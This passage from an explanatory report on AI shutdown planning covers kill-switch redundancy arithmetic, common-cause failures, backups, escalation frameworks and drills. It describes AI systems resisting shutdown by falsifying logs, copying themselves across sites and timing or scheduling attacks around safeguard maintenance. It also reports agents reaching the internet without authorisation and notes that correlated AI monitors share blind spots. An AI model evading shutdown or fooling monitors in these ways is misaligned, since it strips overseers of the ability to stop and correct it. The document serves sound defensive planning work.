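| The same three, with a common cause in 30% of emergencies | 68% |
| A fourth that shares the common cause and works half the time | 70% |
| A fourth that escapes the common cause but works only one time in five | 75% |
| A fourth that escapes the common cause and works half the time | 84% |

This arithmetic applies only where one measure is enough to stop the whole system. If copies run at three sites, and each site has its own three independent measures, the chance of stopping all the copies is 0.875³, or 67%.

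The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators when the tsunami of March 2011 struck. Only one still supplied power after the flood. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked, and its electrical panels stayed dry. The other 12 were all vulnerable to flooding, so they gave much less protection than 12 independent generators would have.

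### What could defeat every measure at once?

Late recognition is the most obvious reason several shutdown measures could fail together, because none of them helps until somebody decides to use it. At OpenAI in 2026, agents first accessed the internet without authorisation 54 days before the alert that led to their shutdown, and extra switches would not have shortened that delay.

Misleading records can have the same effect. The falsified logs in the example by Colgan and colleagues could mislead the firm, the data-centre operator and a judge, who would then all base their decisions on the same false record.

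The people who carry out the measures may also depend on the same network. If staff use the company's systems to revoke credentials, unlock doors and call the utility, an intruder in those systems could obstruct all three.

Adding AI monitors doesn't necessarily help. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows mathematically that monitors built on the same model share a blind spot that adding more of them doesn't remove. If the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, averaging N monitors reduces the error variance to r + (1 − r)/N of a single monitor's. With r = 0.3, ten monitors leave 37% of the variance and a thousand still leave 30%.

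All these calculations treat failures as random, but an AI system that resists shutdown could cause them or wait for them. Suppose each of three safeguards is out of service for repairs 5% of the time. If the repairs are scheduled independently, all three would be out together for about 66 minutes a year. A system that could read the maintenance calendar could wait for those minutes, and if it could also edit the calendar, it could schedule all the repairs for the same day. Success rates based on accidental failures may therefore overstate how well the safeguards would work against an adversary.

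### What makes a system hard to unplug?

Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties that make a system hard to shut down. Enough of any one can make shutdown hard, even without the others.

| Property | Why it makes unplugging harder | What the essay suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before people can react | Building cautiously; faster shutdown mechanisms help only a little |
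| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power or its harmful aims | Tools for understanding models; limits on using opaque ones where much is at stake |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | No clear remedy |
| Dependence | Removing it damages other things people value | Avoiding dependence, or planning how to reduce the damage |
| Defence | It can use weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection against a shutdown | Better security and fewer weapons to take over |
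| Expansionism | It copies itself or acquires more resources | Removing or protecting the resources it uses to grow |

Rapidity and imperceptibility are common causes of failure because they leave too little time for any measure. Sourbut treats them as parts of one problem, in which earlier detection can make up for a slow response and vice versa. Robustness and expansionism mainly defeat cuts at individual sites. A plan with five ways to cut power to one building is strong against a system whose only advantage is moderate speed, but useless against one with copies elsewhere.

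Sourbut thinks dependence will probably cause the first practical difficulties, partly because people may become emotionally attached to AI systems or worry about their welfare. Developers have commercial reasons to make systems fast, robust and widely used, but their incentives to make them defensive or expansionist are more mixed.

### The case for adding a physical measure

The arithmetic supports adding a breaker that fails for different reasons from software. In the table of probabilities, a fourth measure with the same weakness as the first three raises the chance of a successful shutdown by only about one percentage point. A physical measure without that weakness adds about six points even if it works only one time in five, and 16 if it works half the time.

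Some common causes would probably defeat the physical measure too, though. Suppose late recognition accounts for half of the 30% and would also defeat the breaker. Adding a breaker that works half the time then raises the total from 68% to 78%, rather than to 84%. The breaker would provide its full benefit only if the people operating it had their own alarm, perhaps one based on outbound network traffic, and their own way to communicate.

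Perez notes that the AI Kill Switch Act does not expressly require controls in the processors or over the power supply. A company might therefore comply by using only several software controls that all fail when an intruder takes over one administrator account.

Some software measures do reinforce each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program that runs AI agents in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. Restarting a sandbox issues new credentials and cancels the old ones, so staff do not have to remember to cancel them separately. But both steps depend on the program that manages the sandbox, so both would fail if an agent took control of it.

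Measures can also interfere with one another. Disconnecting a building may lock out the remote staff who were about to shut down the model. Cutting the grid supply first warns an AI system inside a data centre, and the backup generators give it time to act. Planners therefore have to decide the order of the measures as well as which ones to use. They also have to control who can authorise them, since Perez warns that spreading the authority to stop a system creates more chances to impersonate someone who has it.

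Each extra measure can also stop a system needlessly. Suppose each of three automatic triggers gives a false alarm in 5% of years and detects 90% of real emergencies, with independent errors. If any one trigger can stop the system, it stops in 99.9% of real emergencies, but it also stops needlessly in 14% of years. Requiring two of the three to agree reduces needless stops to less than 1% of years and still catches 97% of emergencies. Nuclear plants use this kind of voting. Voting helps little when the triggers are weak, because if each detects only half of emergencies, at least two will agree in only half.

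### When too many people need the system

Even a reliable switch may go unused if hospitals, payments or the electricity grid depend on the system. The expected disruption is then another common cause of failure, because people who hesitate to use one disruptive measure will probably hesitate to use the next.

*Can't we just unplug it?* compares such systems to companies that are "too big to fail". Every service that a shutdown would damage is valuable to somebody, who has a reason to oppose the shutdown. The "we" in the title may therefore disagree about whether to unplug the system. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still be unable to do so in practice, because it has no workable alternative.

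Two recent outages show the damage sudden stops can do. The first began at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025. For resilience, AWS ran three copies of a program that updated the network addresses of a widely used database service. One copy ran late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no address. AWS restored the database within about three hours, but problems in services that depended on it continued for about 15 hours in total. The outage affected British banks, messaging apps and the UK tax authority's website, among others, and the outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports.

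The copies that AWS had added for reliability helped cause the failure. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, even with good safety devices, because designers cannot foresee every way that failures will interact. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, applies this argument to AI. The argument is also a reason to keep a shutdown system simple.

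The second outage began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers already scanning the networks of 2,232 US hospitals found disruptions at 759 of them. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, compared with at least $90 million for Egypt's five-day internet shutdown.

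Neither event was an AI shutdown, and stopping one model should usually cost much less because most computers would keep running. But the costs could grow as companies give AI more of their work. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they used AI agents at least moderately. Only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

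### Handing over to a backup

A backup can make people more willing to order a shutdown because it reduces the harm from the shutdown itself. Suppose a measure has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If the shutdown would cost $100 million, it is worth ordering only when the system threatens more than $200 million of harm. If a good backup cuts the cost to $10 million, the threshold falls to $20 million, and officials can act much earlier.

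The handover has several steps:

1. Staff or software detect that the main system has stopped, or receive notice that it will.
2. The organisation stops sending it new work and finds out which tasks are unfinished.
3. The backup takes over the most urgent tasks, using a recent copy of the data.
4. Other tasks wait, or staff do them by hand.
5. When the main system is safe to use again, staff reconcile the two sets of records before switching back.

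Planners set limits in advance on how long the service may be unavailable and how much recent data it may lose. A payment system might tolerate only seconds of either, whereas an office that answers routine letters could stop for a week.

The backup must also be able to handle the work. Suppose a hospital group uses AI to check 1,000 scans a day, 200 of them urgent, and its doctors can check 300 by hand. During a shutdown, the doctors can keep up with the urgent scans, but 700 others accumulate every day, so 2,100 are waiting after three days. If the AI can check 1,500 a day when it returns, clearing the backlog takes a little over four days. If staff cuts had left the doctors able to check only 100 scans a day, patients with urgent scans would be at risk from the first day, and the hospital would have a strong reason to resist the shutdown.

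A second AI model can take over more of the work than people can, but it has to come from a different developer and run on different computers. Otherwise the order or fault that stops the first model may also stop the second. It also should not depend on the same cloud region, as AWS customers in the Gulf found when drone strikes disabled two zones at once.

Customers may have little time to switch. Anthropic withdrew its two models within hours of the US government's order in June 2026, according to Lawfare. On 22 June the technology startup Legion LegalTech sued the government over the order. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warns that such a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

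A backup is easier to justify if it also helps in ordinary failures. Jackson argues that companies and countries able to limit the damage from AI accidents could end up ahead of rivals that adopted AI sooner, because long-run success depends on the benefits of AI minus that damage. A hospital that keeps enough trained staff to work without AI pays for them every year, but it can use them in a cloud outage or a cyberattack as well as in a government-ordered AI shutdown.

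### Matching the measure to the danger

Several frameworks are meant to establish in advance which measure fits which emergency. Gruetzemacher's is the most detailed and combines three classes of severity with two kinds of cause.

| Class | If the AI is working against people | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: measures limited to one facility | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; using another AI against it | Automatic kill switches; sandboxes; steps that need human approval |
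| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks; denying it computing; an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; dividing national networks; emergency controls on computing |
| 2: widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries; cutting links across borders |

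An accident might involve many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden stock-market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases, because separating the agents usually ends the problem and operators can soon reconnect them. Against an AI that resists, people should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

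The distinction is useful but may be hard to apply in time. If officials mistake a hostile AI for an accident, they may reset the breaker and let it continue. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two apart matters but leaves the method to future work. Until one exists, restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode", which Gruetzemacher also recommends, would limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis.

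Under Gruetzemacher's rule, officials should move up a class only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. The rule prevents overreaction, but it can delay action too long if officials count only the damage so far. Suppose total damage starts at $1 million and doubles every day, and a class 1 measure would cost $1 billion. The damage reaches that level after ten days, and one more day adds another billion. Officials who expect the doubling to continue should act well before the tenth day.

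Sienicki and Sienicki propose the principle that the graver an action's possible consequences, the stronger the authorisation it should need and the fewer weaknesses its separate checks should share. They wrote this about what AI systems should be allowed to do, but it also suits a decision to shut down infrastructure. They add that the rule has to allow for urgency. Stronger authorisation protects against mistakes but makes the order less likely to arrive in time. If three officials must approve a shutdown, and each independently has a 90% chance of replying in time, there is only a 73% chance that all three will.

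Other scales could help officials choose a class. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort incidents by severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. They call a severe incident "bounded" if people can readily interrupt it and "strict" if it is persistent, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains. Shutdown measures are most useful in the bounded case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs, starting from level 0, at which nobody has observed any in research, testing or use. Such a scale could support a small early response before there is any damage to measure.

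When Somani and colleagues reviewed companies' safety frameworks in 2025, the companies had not agreed on thresholds for what counts as an emergency. Without agreed thresholds, people may spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about whether it is one.

### What would a shutdown drill measure?

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers hold regular exercises. A discussion exercise such as RAND's Robot Insurgency can reveal disagreements about who should act, but it can't show whether a breaker opens. A full drill would stop a real system and record the time at each stage:

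1. An organiser plants a realistic sign of trouble without telling the people on duty.
2. Somebody notices it and reports it.
3. Staff identify the model, its copies and the computers they run on.
4. A person with authority orders the shutdown.
5. Staff carry it out, including at night and without their usual network.
6. An independent observer confirms that every copy has stopped.
7. Backups carry the essential services until staff restart the system safely.

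*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives human oversight credit only if somebody has tested it with planted errors and a realistic workload. The test should measure how often reviewers detect problems, how often they intervene by mistake, how quickly they escalate problems and whether they have the authority to act. If reviewers can't block or reverse an action, the claim of oversight fails. For systems that could do great harm, a company's measurement of its own oversight doesn't count.

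A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown measure is reliable. A measure that fails 10% of the time would still pass ten independent drills in a row 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, a company would need 29 consecutive successes, which would take more than 14 years at two drills a year. Companies could learn faster by pooling results from many similar sites, or by testing each stage separately and more often.

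Testing each measure separately would miss common causes of failure, though, so some drills have to combine the measures. If a common cause defeats all the measures at once 30% of the time, ten combined drills have a 97% chance of revealing it at least once, provided the drills reproduce it. To reproduce such causes, organisers should falsify some of the logs, disable the company's messaging system or keep the usual decision-maker out of reach.

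Most timings come from real events, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of its models and OpenAI's nine-day search for the last running copy. It is unclear whether any company or government has published a full shutdown drill with timings from the first alarm to the last copy. A common standard could come from the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to McEachran, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents.

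Publishing the full results of a test would be unwise, because an AI system or a criminal group could use them to find the slowest step. A company could instead give the full results to an inspector and publish only the total time, the number of copies that staff missed and the date of the next test.
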